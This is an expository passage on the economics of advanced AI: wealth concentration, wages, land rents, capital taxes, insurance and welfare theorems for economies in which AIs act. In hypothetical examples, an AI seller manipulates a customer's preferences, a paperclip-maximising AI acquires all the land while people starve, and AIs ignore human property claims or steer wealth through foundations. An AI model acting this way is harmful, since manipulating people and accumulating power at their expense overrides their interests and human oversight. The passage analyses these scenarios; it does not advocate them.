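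W₁(t)/W₂(t) = [W₁(0)/W₂(0)] × e^((g₁ − g₂)t).

The ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's grows at the difference between their growth rates, here 4 percent a year. If the first group starts with 1 percent of all wealth, the ratio has to grow 99-fold before the group owns half. With continuous compounding, that takes ln 99/0.04, or about 115 years. If the groups' wealth grew at 30 and 20 percent instead, it would take about 46 years. In either case, the first group would own 99 percent after the same length of time again.

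Neither group has overcharged or robbed anyone. At 3 percent growth, the second group's wealth is 31 times as large after 115 years, although its share has fallen by half.

Few human fortunes have grown this steadily for a century, because heirs divide and spend them and wars destroy them. An AI that could own property would have no heirs and no natural lifespan, so it might maintain the difference for much longer.

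### Ramsey's conjecture

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by guessing that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) traces what economists have since proved about his guess.

Each household in these models has a rate of impatience, which is the return it needs before it will put off spending. Suppose one household's rate is 2 percent, another's is 5 percent, and capital earns 6 percent, so both save. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. The second household stops saving when the return reaches 5 percent and starts to spend its capital when the return drops below that. The first household keeps saving until the return reaches 2 percent, by which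 time the second owns nothing.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the guess for an economy that has stopped changing and in which nobody can borrow against future wages. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else spends exactly what they earn. Truman Bewley found that when people can borrow freely, the impatient households owe so much that they consume nothing after a certain date.

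An economy may never settle into Becker's equilibrium. Mitra and Sorger prove that it would if the model treats time as continuous. In versions with yearly steps, ownership can keep fluctuating, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a stream of newcomers who start with nothing, and find that less patient people can then keep some capital too.

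Every household in these models takes prices as given, so competition is perfect. Even a small difference in patience is enough for the most patient households to end up owning the capital, because the return on capital eventually settles at a level where only they are willing to keep holding it.

An AI's patience would depend more on its goal than on its intelligence. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and did not care when it made them, would reinvest nearly everything for as long as that meant more paperclips later, whereas an AI that wanted a museum clock to be right today would spend money on the clock today.

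### Betting against someone who knows more

Wealth can also flow to whoever predicts the future best. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, only people's discount factors and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who still has wealth in the long run, and their taste for risk makes no difference.

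*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates this with a market that has two possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome depends on a coin that comes up heads 60 percent of the time, which an AI knows, while a person thinks the coin is fair. Each has $100 to spend on tickets that pay out on heads or on tails, and each splits the money to match the probabilities they believe. The AI puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while the person puts $50 on each. Holders of the winning tickets share the whole $200 in proportion to what they spent on them. The AI ends up with about $109 and the person with $91 if the coin lands heads, or about $89 and $111 if it lands tails.

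Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of the AI's wealth to the person's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average growth of the ratio per toss is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02.

The AI gains on the person by about 2 percent a toss, as a more patient owner gains by a few percent a year. If it started with 1 percent of the money, it would typically own half after about 230 tosses. It would gain much more slowly if the person made a smaller mistake. Against a person who thought the chance of heads was 59 percent, the AI would need about 22,000 tosses to own half, though a trading program could make that many bets in a day.

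A patient trader with wrong beliefs can outlast a less patient one with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley score each trader by taking the logarithm of the discount factor and subtracting the average loss per toss from wrong beliefs. Everyone without the top score eventually loses everything. A trader who knows the true odds and has a discount factor of 0.96 scores −0.041. A more patient trader, who wrongly thinks the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.99, scores −0.030 and ends up with all the money.

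The person in the example goes broke even though, as the competition argument assumes, they enter each bet willingly, at a competitive price and without fraud. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) raises this objection to the usual argument for letting people trade whatever they like. When two people bet because they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In the paper's simulations, restrictions such as borrowing limits often leave people better off by the measures it uses.

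The result about accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe a trader who is too optimistic, saves too much as a result, and comes to dominate the market. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find that when people can trade only a risk-free bond, less informed traders gain wealth and better informed traders end up at their debt limit. The better informed traders can't use the bond to bet directly on what they know, so differences in saving matter more.

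Real markets are incomplete, which gives people some protection from a superintelligence with better forecasts. AI might weaken that protection by making it easy to write contracts on almost anything. But Blume and Easley's proof requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits, and they warn that it may fail if the economy grows too quickly. An economy full of superintelligences might grow that quickly.

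### Why more capital used to raise wages

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become more concentrated until a war or another shock breaks up the large fortunes. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They attribute the difference to how well machines can replace workers.

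As long as production needs workers, the rich cannot keep raising their share of income by saving. When tools are plentiful, an extra tool adds little to output, but an extra worker adds more than when tools were scarce. Accumulating capital therefore lowers its return and raises wages. If the return falls fast enough, capital owners as a group end up with less income than before.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent dearer relative to capital, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by σ percent. Suppose an economy has capital worth 100, which earns 33 a year, while workers earn 67. In a standard model with a fixed number of workers, capital income divided by wages is

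½ × k^((σ−1)/σ),

where k is the amount of capital compared with the starting amount. The table shows what happens when capital grows tenfold.

| | Wages | Capital income | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 0.5 | 136 | 7 | 5% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 2 | 115 | 181 | 61% |

When σ is below 1, most of the benefit of accumulation goes to workers. When σ is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, so capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates. Wages rise in both cases because the example leaves out the direct loss of jobs to machines.

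Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, has been below 1, at least for the United States. This means that capital does not easily replace labour. They expect full automation to change this. If robots can do the work people do, a shortage of workers no longer limits the use of other machines, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises towards 100 percent.

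A constant return on capital would also change Ramsey's result. Hayashi explains that the wealth of patient households would then grow without limit, while that of impatient ones would shrink towards zero. With a return of 10 percent, households with impatience rates of 3 and 7 percent would both keep getting richer, because both rates are below the return, but the less patient household's share of total wealth would still fall towards zero.

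Ownership of capital is already concentrated. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to running robots or computers.

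Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with those who are richest when the transition occurs, save the most, take neither too much nor too little risk, and can commit themselves or their heirs to carrying on. Someone who spent an inherited fortune could never earn it back, because people could no longer get rich from wages.

Labour's share of American income had been falling before the AI boom. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the boom to speed up the fall, because data centres use a lot of capital, employ few people, and draw investment away from factories and housing. The share might fall faster for these reasons even if AI could replace very few workers. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that machines and workers have become gross substitutes.

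### AIs as owners

Trammell and Patel discuss which people will end up owning the world's wealth. AIs could also end up owning it if they can hold property. In his Quillette essay, Hanson divides the world into AIs (group A), people who own AIs or the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land (group B), and everyone else (group C). Almost everybody is in group C today. Hanson expects groups A and B to gain wealth relative to group C as AIs become more valuable, even if all three save at similar rates and lose similar amounts to theft. Group A could gain wealth relative to the other two if AIs were more patient, more productive or better protected from theft.

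Hanson also expects competition to hold AIs' pay close to their running costs, so intelligence alone would not make an AI rich. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the share of income that goes to equipment. In its model, production needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI can do all the thinking, equipment such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. An AI would therefore get rich from owning equipment, such as data centres, rather than from its own work.

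AIs start with nothing, but they might not need much. Suppose they keep a small agency rent, worth 0.1 percent of human wealth each year, and their wealth grows at 7 percent while people's grows at 3 percent. They would own half of everything after about 91 years, sooner than a group that began with 1 percent but received no rent. If AI and human wealth grew at the same rate, AIs would need nearly 700 years to reach half through the rent alone. What AIs do with a rent therefore matters much more than its size, which supports Christiano's view that ordinary rents could be enough.

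In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel for assuming that people would remain the owners of capital. He argues that the best returns would go to AIs that someone had told, directly or indirectly, to seek them. He concludes that if AIs can own capital, they will end up controlling all of it.

Banning AIs from owning property, as Gans proposed for physical things, would only partly prevent this. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and charitable foundations to hold a growing share of wealth, because these can commit to spending slowly. American foundations must normally pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation earning several times that rate would still grow quickly. If an AI managed such a foundation for a donor who had died, it could direct a growing fortune without legally owning any of it.

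Group B might also stop needing anyone else's savings, a point that Edhan and Hellman (2026) call breakaway in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Suppose further automation requires an investment of 40 a year. Owners of ordinary capital earn 60 and save 30 percent of it, and owners of AI workers earn 40 and save half. Together they save 38, so the other 2 must come from workers' savings. If the AI workers' earnings rise to 50, the owners together save 43 and no longer need the workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen even if total output falls, because income has moved to people who put more of it into automation.

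### Can people keep their share?

People own nearly everything at the start, so they could hold on to the assets that AIs will want. In the coin example, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, which is the average of the two bettors' beliefs weighted by their money. A newcomer who knew nothing about the coin could put 55 percent of her money on heads and 45 percent on tails, and she would get back exactly what she put in whichever side came up. An index fund, which buys a little of every listed company, works in much the same way, so its owner can avoid betting against a superintelligence without having to outguess it.

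The owner also has to reinvest enough to keep up with the AIs. If AIs spend 1 percent of their wealth a year and a person with the same investments spends 4 percent, the person's wealth halves relative to the AIs' wealth every 23 years. Only people who are already rich could live on 1 percent of their wealth.

Index funds also cannot buy assets that are not publicly traded. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and technology that outsiders find hard to value. In a comment on their essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that humanity's share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know which ones mattered before any index included them.

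Trammell and Patel expect differences in investing skill to matter little in the end, because everyone with the same budget will be able to buy the same AI advice. But budgets will differ. If advice that raises returns by one percentage point costs $10,000 a year, it is worth buying for someone with more than $1 million invested, but not for someone with $50,000. Small investors could share the cost through a fund, and Trammell and Patel suggest changing the law to make such pooling easier. AI might also help outsiders value private firms. Whether the rich would keep their advantage depends on which of these changes went further.

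Someone with few assets could buy insurance instead. Hanson proposes a policy that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs, backed by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that group B owns. He thinks this would be cheaper and more reliable than a basic income paid from local taxes, since the new wealth might be concentrated in a few countries. People would have to buy the policy while they still had wages and the risk still seemed remote.

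### Taxing capital

A tax could stop one group's share of wealth from rising. If two groups' wealth grows at 7 and 3 percent a year, an annual tax of 4 percent on the first group's wealth would keep their shares constant, provided neither group changed its behaviour in response. If each group owned half and the revenue went to the slower-growing group, 2 percent would be enough. Trammell and Patel favour a tax that rises with wealth, and they want it to be worldwide because investors would otherwise build their robot factories in countries with lower taxes. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries reinvests all returns in the one with the lower tax, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years when annual returns are 5 percent, but in less than a year when they are 100 percent.

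The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers, because savers can avoid it by not saving. Suppose that in the table's economy with σ = 2, capital loses 10 percent of its value each year and savers want a 5 percent return after tax. Without a tax, capital grows to about 33 times its original amount, and wages reach 171. If the government takes half of the return after depreciation, savers need 10 percent before tax, so capital stops at about six times its original amount and wages at 100. The tax raises about 31, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

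This objection is serious while most people still earn wages. It weakens as wages become unimportant, because someone with neither capital nor a useful skill would gain from almost any tax whose proceeds were shared. Zvi adds that a fully automated economy would be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone.

Growiec and colleagues favour policies that spread the income from capital widely, such as giving people capital directly or paying them a basic income out of capital taxes. They also observe that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether profits go to foreigners or to AIs that own themselves. Either way, the government can't redistribute the profits unless it can tax them where they arise.

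### How far machines can replace people

Albrecht also objects that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising capital share to one of 100 percent. Unless labour becomes worthless, capital's share can reach 100 percent only if capital grows without limit, and that requires the return on new machines to stay high enough to attract savings however many machines there are. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level. Rapid progress could do the same, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent annual return, new machines must always earn at least 33 percent a year.

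In the table's economy with σ = 2, the return on capital before depreciation starts at 33 percent and falls towards 11 percent but never below it. If savers required a return of only 8 percent, capital would accumulate forever and labour's share would shrink to nothing. If they required 15 percent, as in the tax example, accumulation would stop when capital's share reached 74 percent, and if they required 33 percent, it would never begin.

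Albrecht's argument implies a limit on capital's share of total income, but not on how few people can own the capital. In Becker's economy, capital also stops accumulating at some point, but the most patient household still ends up owning all of it, while everyone else has wages to live on.

### Property claims and peaceful decline

All these calculations assume that share ownership will still be honored in a century. Zvi agrees that extreme inequality would follow from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI would become so capable while remaining under human control and current property law. Thompson finds it more realistic that people would lose control of AI. If AI did bring people abundance instead, he would expect their ideas about property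 to change considerably.

Property rights could therefore fail either because AIs ignore human claims or because people vote to cancel the largest claims, including those held by AIs. Cancelling those claims would be bad for the richest owners but could be good for everyone else, if voters still had the power to cancel them.

If property lasts, losing wealth relative to AIs would not obviously be a disaster. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people live alongside AIs without a catastrophe but their share of wealth and influence declines. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance as a class, but many did well individually, especially those who invested in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

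Barnett also makes a moral argument. We let children grow up to become independent and perhaps powerful, and he thinks it would be wrong to deny AIs with sufficiently sophisticated minds the same freedom just because they are not biological. This would not persuade someone who doubts that such AIs would have experiences or goals of any value. Zvi, who shares few of Barnett's expectations, also sees nothing wrong with vast inequality in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while others owned galaxies, if the political system was stable enough for him to enjoy it.

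The arithmetic partly supports them. In the opening example, where one group's wealth grows at 7 percent a year and the other's at 3 percent, the slower group's share falls from 99 percent to 1 percent in 230 years, yet its wealth grows nearly a thousandfold. If prices stayed the same, its members could buy nearly a thousand times as much of anything factories can make more of. But nobody can produce more land, and if its price rose in line with total wealth, the group could afford only about a hundredth as much of it as before. The aristocrats were better placed in this respect, because they already owned the land when their decline began.

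## What a competitive market guarantees to people

Most people own no farmland and few shares, so in an economy full of AIs they would depend on what others would pay for their work. The First Welfare Theorem is the best-known result about how well markets serve people. It applies to a competitive equilibrium, where every buyer and seller takes prices as given and supply equals demand for every good. Under certain conditions, such an equilibrium is what economists call efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

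Suppose Ruth owns 10 loaves of bread and Omar owns 10 bundles of firewood. Loaves and bundles cost $1 each, and Ruth and Omar trade until each has five of both. Now suppose Ruth would prefer a different division of the same goods, and Omar would like it no less. At market prices, Ruth's new share must cost more than $10, or she would have bought it already. Omar's must cost at least $10, because if it cost $9, he could have bought it and spent the last dollar on something else he wanted. Together the two shares would cost more than $20, but all the bread and firewood is worth only $20. So no other division could make Ruth better off without making Omar worse off.

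The general proof adds up these costs for everyone. Let p be the list of prices, xᵢ what person i has in equilibrium, and yᵢ what that person would have under the alternative. Then

p·y₁ + … + p·yₙ > p·x₁ + … + p·xₙ.

Firms already produce whatever is worth most at these prices, so they could not supply the more expensive total on the left.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Everyone takes prices as given. A leader that charges 50.50 for something that costs 1 does not.
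- Everything people care about has a price. If smoke from Omar's fire bothered Ruth, the prices of bread and firewood would leave it out.
- Buyers know what they are buying, unlike the buyers of Ely and Szentes's self-copying machines.
- People's wants do not change in the course of trading.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

The theorem also takes initial ownership as given. If Ruth had owned all the bread and firewood, Omar would have had nothing to offer her, and she would have kept everything. That outcome would have been efficient too, because Omar could have gotten a loaf only if Ruth gave one up. A companion theorem shows that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing property and then letting people trade.

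### An efficient famine

Economists who prove that a competitive equilibrium exists usually assume that everyone could survive without trading. Under that assumption, nobody starves in a market, because people trade only to do better than they would alone. Hardly anyone in a modern economy could survive without trading. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops the assumption. In its model, farmers grow a single crop, using land and labour in fixed proportions.

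Suppose growing a sack of grain takes one acre and one week of work. Mara owns 10 acres and Jon owns none. Each can work 12 weeks a year and needs four sacks to survive. The land yields 10 sacks, enough to feed them both, but Mara can farm all of it herself in 10 weeks, so Jon's work is worth nothing to her. She ends up with 10 sacks and he starves. If Mara always prefers more grain to less, this outcome is efficient, because giving Jon any of her grain would make her worse off.

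Mara would hardly be a price taker in a village of two, so Coles and Hammond assume a very large number of farmers. The result is much the same. For example, 60 of 100 people with the same needs and abilities might own 900 acres between them. If everyone lived, there would be 1,200 weeks of labour for 900 weeks of work, and competition for jobs would push the wage below the third of a sack a week that a landless worker needs. In equilibrium, 25 of the 40 landless people starve, which reduces the supply of labour to 900 weeks. The other 15 survive on exactly four sacks each, although they are no different from those who died. The harvest is 900 sacks, more than twice what all 100 people needed.

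Land reform would save everyone. In the village of two, equal shares would give Mara and Jon five sacks each. An 80 percent tax on rent would also work. Because labour is free, the rent on the land is the whole crop, so the tax would raise eight sacks, enough to give each of them four. Mara would also keep the remaining two. Cheaper food would not help Jon, who has no income to spend on it. Coles and Hammond show that a food subsidy funded by taxes on rent or wages also saves nobody in the larger economy, though this result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour.

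They conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure in the usual sense. If monopolies had caused it, more competition would remedy it, but competition in the model is already perfect. Real famines can resemble the model. Turgot, who administered the Limousin region of France during the famine of 1770, attributed much of it to people's lack of money rather than to a shortage of grain.

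### Always something to trade

Jon starves because nobody needs his work. Some economists, including Noah Smith in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), reply that this would not happen to people living alongside superintelligence, because an AI with more valuable work to do would leave some work to them.

In Smith's example, an AI produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the human would produce only $20 an hour as an engineer, the two produce $1,020 an hour when the AI sees patients and she designs circuits, and $2,200 when they swap jobs. The AI is better at both jobs, but they produce the most when she is the doctor. This would still be true if the AI were a thousand times better at both.

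Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade but, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes, not how they will divide the gain. A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that the work will pay for food.

The doctor's wage cannot rise above the cost of having an AI do the same work. One hour of AI time replaces five hours of hers, so she can charge at most a fifth of the AI's hourly price. If AI time costs $2,000 an hour, her limit is $400 an hour, so she can earn the full $200 an hour that her work is worth. If AI time costs 10 cents an hour, she can earn at most two cents an hour.

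### What an hour of AI time costs

Smith expects AI time to stay expensive because computing power will always be limited. Making AI more abundant would also make society richer, and a richer society would bid more for AI's most valuable uses. He calls high wages possible, perhaps even likely, but not guaranteed.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects that this applies one sound economic principle and ignores another. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he considers an AI that can do whatever an ambitious person can, from founding companies to controlling robots. When the human population grows, wages don't fall in the long run, because people find new things to do. By that principle, AI time should stay expensive. But when demand for a manufactured good grows, its price eventually falls, because manufacturers expand their factories and learn to produce it more cheaply.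 Chips, electricity and robots are manufactured goods, so AI time should also become cheap. Byrnes guesses that running such an AI would cost well under 10 cents an hour.

He thinks the price at any moment depends on whether the uses for AI or the factories that make it are growing faster. If both principles hold, the economy should grow by far more than 100 percent a year, which contradicts a third piece of conventional wisdom, that economies never grow that fast. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, he blames part of the confusion on the words "labour" and "capital", which lead economists to treat AI as an ordinary tool. One commenter on that post replied that economists mostly just doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so.

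Byrnes has the better argument about the long run if anyone can build more computing power, because new data centres would then push the price of an hour of AI time down to what it costs to provide. Computing power will always be limited, as Smith says, but a limited good can still sell for roughly what it costs to make, as bread does. AI time would stay expensive only if something kept builders from adding more computing power.

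The economist Bryan Caplan asked his doctoral students what would happen if researchers patented a perfect substitute for human labour that cost nothing to copy. In his answer, *AI and GE*, wages fall while the patent lasts but stay above zero, because the owner limits the supply of AIs to keep their price up. After the patent expires, wages fall to zero. Output per person rises sharply, but all of it goes to owners of land, capital and other assets, and people who have only their labour to sell starve unless they receive charity or redistributed income.

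Competition between AI firms is therefore good for their customers but bad for workers who do the same job. In the earlier example, where each unit of work costs an AI firm 1, a person who could do the same work might charge nearly 50.50 while one firm had a monopoly, but no more than 1 once rivals had pushed the price down to 1. In the competition argument, this fall in price is how the public shares in AI's benefits. But someone who lives by selling labour may lose more as a worker than they gain as a customer.

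### Cheap work and cheap goods

A wage of two cents an hour might still buy a great deal if AIs also made everything very cheap. Finding out whether it would requires a model of both wages and prices, such as the one in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

In the model, computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. The economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of certain "bottleneck" work, which might include energy production. Computers eventually do some of each kind of bottleneck work. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, may remain entirely human because automating it would waste computing power.

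Once computers do all the bottleneck work, a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose it takes 500 units of computing power to replace an hour of a plumber's work, and one more unit adds 4 cents to output. The plumber then earns $20 an hour. If the supply of computing power doubles, output roughly doubles, but the plumber still earns $20. Wages for the work that stays human have a similar limit, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of doing so.

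The effect on a person's wage depends on whether AI improves at everything or only at that person's job. If all work came to need a tenth of the computing power, each unit of computing power would add ten times as much to output, and the plumber would still earn $20 in real terms. If only plumbing came to need a tenth, the plumber's wage would fall to about $2.

Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because human work stays roughly constant while computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match eight billion human brains. One estimate of its long-run limit is 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make labour's share less than a trillionth of a trillionth.

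Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a small group of workers who produce things the old way in a zone without AI. If these workers were earning less in the AI economy than they could produce in the zone, moving them there would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be earning at least as much as before. The result applies to the total wages of all workers, and someone whose rare skill becomes easy to copy could still earn much less.

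Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined total of wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This is reassuring for people as a group, but not necessarily for someone like Jon, who owned no land.

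### One acre, two uses

Suppose an acre can either grow a year's food for one person or hold solar panels that power machines doing the work of 100 people. If the machines cost nothing, their owner can pay as much rent for the acre as 100 workers earn. A farmer has to match that rent, so one person's food for a year costs as much as 100 workers earn in a year. One worker's yearly wage then buys less than four days' food. This is true at any wage, because the rent rises with the wage.

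The worker still has something to trade, and every exchange is voluntary. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the related point that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But a worker with no land could not survive alone, and being able to trade with AIs does not change that.

Costly machines would leave less money for rent. If hardware cost 90 percent of the machines' revenue, the rent would equal the wages of ten workers, and one worker's wage would buy about five weeks' food. Hardware would have to cost 99 percent of the revenue for that wage to buy a year's food.

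These numbers illustrate Smith's argument that wages can stay high if AI faces limits that people do not, such as a shortage of chips. He cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so he infers that something other than energy makes computing power expensive. But each new factory has produced far more computing power than the last, and the cost of a computation has fallen enormously. Rising factory costs are therefore weak evidence that hardware costs will keep taking up nearly all of what the machines earn.

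Smith takes competition for resources seriously. He says motor vehicles wiped out work for horses indirectly, by making city land and people's time too valuable to spend on keeping horses. He also mentions the Colorado River, where farms use so much water that households sometimes run short, and the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that the main economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres.

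A law that reserved slightly more than an acre of farmland per person would keep the rent on that land low, since data centres could not bid for it. The law would probably reduce total output, but workers could still afford food. Giving each person an acre would protect them more directly. They could grow a year's food on it, or rent it to a machine owner and use the income to buy the same amount of food, however high food prices had risen.

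### Insurance against losing one's wage

People without land might instead buy Hanson's insurance against AI suddenly taking most jobs. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year and the policy pays $300,000, a fair premium would be $3,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs. The AI-related assets backing the policy would rise sharply in value just when the insurer had to pay. If they rose fivefold, $60,000 of assets would be enough to back each policy.

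A payout fixed in dollars could still leave people hungry if AI had bid up the price of land. Paying people in shares of the portfolio would solve this to the extent that the portfolio included farmland and energy, because the shares would then rise in value with the cost of food. The premium would also be more than many of the world's people earn in a year, so somebody else would have to pay it.

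Hanson's policy covers a sudden loss of jobs, but Restrepo finds that the change could be gradual or sudden. If computing power is the main limit, firms automate each kind of work slowly, and total wages rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful and progress in algorithms is the limit, wages in an occupation drop suddenly once AI can do every task in it. A policy that paid out only when most jobs disappeared at once would not help people if jobs disappeared one occupation at a time.

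Insurance against individual layoffs would cover them, but insurers would have to decide whether AI had caused each one. The podcast *Justified Posteriors* raises this problem in an episode on a proposal for "AI Adjustment Insurance". Hanson's policy avoids the problem because the payout depends on the whole economy, so nobody has to show why a particular person lost a job.

### When AIs choose, and change what people want

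The First Welfare Theorem treats people as the ones who choose and machines as tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates it for economies in which AIs also make choices. Some AIs in this version are still tools. Others are delegates, which choose on a person's behalf. AIs can also have welfare of their own, either because they act for themselves or because they are conscious or can feel. The outcome is efficient for everyone whose welfare counts if seven conditions hold:

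1. People settle whose welfare counts before trading begins.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection.
3. An AI delegate chooses what the person it serves would choose, or that person's budget includes a charge that corrects the difference.
4. Nobody manipulates another's autonomy, beliefs or wants without paying for it or being subject to rules on it.
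5. Prices or institutions take account of each product's origin, quality and alignment, and of who is liable for it.
6. Everyone takes prices as given, and everyone whose welfare counts chooses the best they can afford.
7. Everyone whose welfare counts would always like a little more of something that has a price.

The proof adds up costs as in the case of Ruth and Omar. If every AI is a tool and the other additions make no difference, the result is the ordinary theorem. Perrier stresses that when a condition fails, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, though the outcome may still be efficient. The theorem is therefore most useful as a checklist of conditions, and it would be hard to show that a real economy meets them all.

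Perrier also calculates how much an owner can lose by relying on an imperfect delegate. Suppose a shopping AI misjudges each laptop's value to its owner by at most $30. It might overrate one laptop by $30 and underrate the best one by $30, so it could choose a laptop worth up to $60 less than the best. The loss is at most twice the largest error. This gives no useful limit if nobody knows how large the errors can be, as with a superintelligence whose goals are uncertain.

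The condition about manipulation matters because the ordinary theorem takes people's wants as given. Suppose a gadget costs $10 to make and a customer values it at $2. A seller's AI spends $5 on a campaign, tailored to her weaknesses, that makes her willing to pay $30. She buys the gadget at that price, the seller earns $15, and the market clears. She got what she paid for by her new wants, but by her old ones she lost $28, which is $13 more than the seller gained.

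Competition would not remove this waste. If rivals used the same technique, the price would fall to $15, which just covers production and persuasion. The sellers would make no profit, but she would still have paid $15 for something she had valued at $2. An honest seller could not win her back by charging $10 if she now wanted only the gadgets promoted in the campaigns. Perrier suggests a charge on manipulation equal to the harm it does. To set the charge, a regulator would need to know what she would have wanted without the manipulation, and a superintelligence might be able to make that very hard to find out.

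An AI that owns land and makes paperclips for its own sake is neither a tool nor a delegate. Under the condition about whose welfare counts, the theorem therefore covers it only if its paperclips count as welfare. The AI could then own all the land while every person starved, and the outcome could still meet all seven conditions.

### A market that splits in two

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes instead that weaker agents would not trade with superintelligent ones at all. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AIs. Each agent decides what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction on everyone else's. It cares only about its long-run satisfaction per period, so it needs to keep money coming back.

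Suppose two agents spend all their money on each other's products, so each holds half the money on average. If the first agent bought only its own products while the second kept buying from it, the first would eventually hold all the money. Buying from the second leaves it with half as much, so it does this only if each dollar then brings at least twice the satisfaction.

Suppose there are two superintelligent agents and two humans, and any buyer gets more for a dollar from either superintelligence than from either human. The superintelligences never buy from the humans, because they get more by buying from each other or themselves. Any money a human paid to a superintelligence would therefore never return to the humans. The humans foresee this and trade only with each other, so they gain nothing from the superintelligences.

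The result depends on the assumption that a dollar buys a fixed amount of satisfaction from each seller. In a real market, a human whose work was worth a hundredth as much as the superintelligence's could charge less than a hundredth of its price. The superintelligence would then have a reason to buy from the human, as in Smith's example. The model also leaves out what people enjoy before their money runs out. Someone who spent their savings on a superintelligence's cancer cure would count as having gained nothing, though they might live for decades.

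One part of the argument still holds when prices are flexible. People can keep buying from AIs only if money flows back to them, through AIs buying their work, paying rent or dividends on things people own, or paying taxes that governments share out. In the discussion of *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes applies the same reasoning to jobs that exist because customers prefer a human. These jobs move money between people but bring in none from AIs, so people with no other income would gradually spend all their wealth on AI products.

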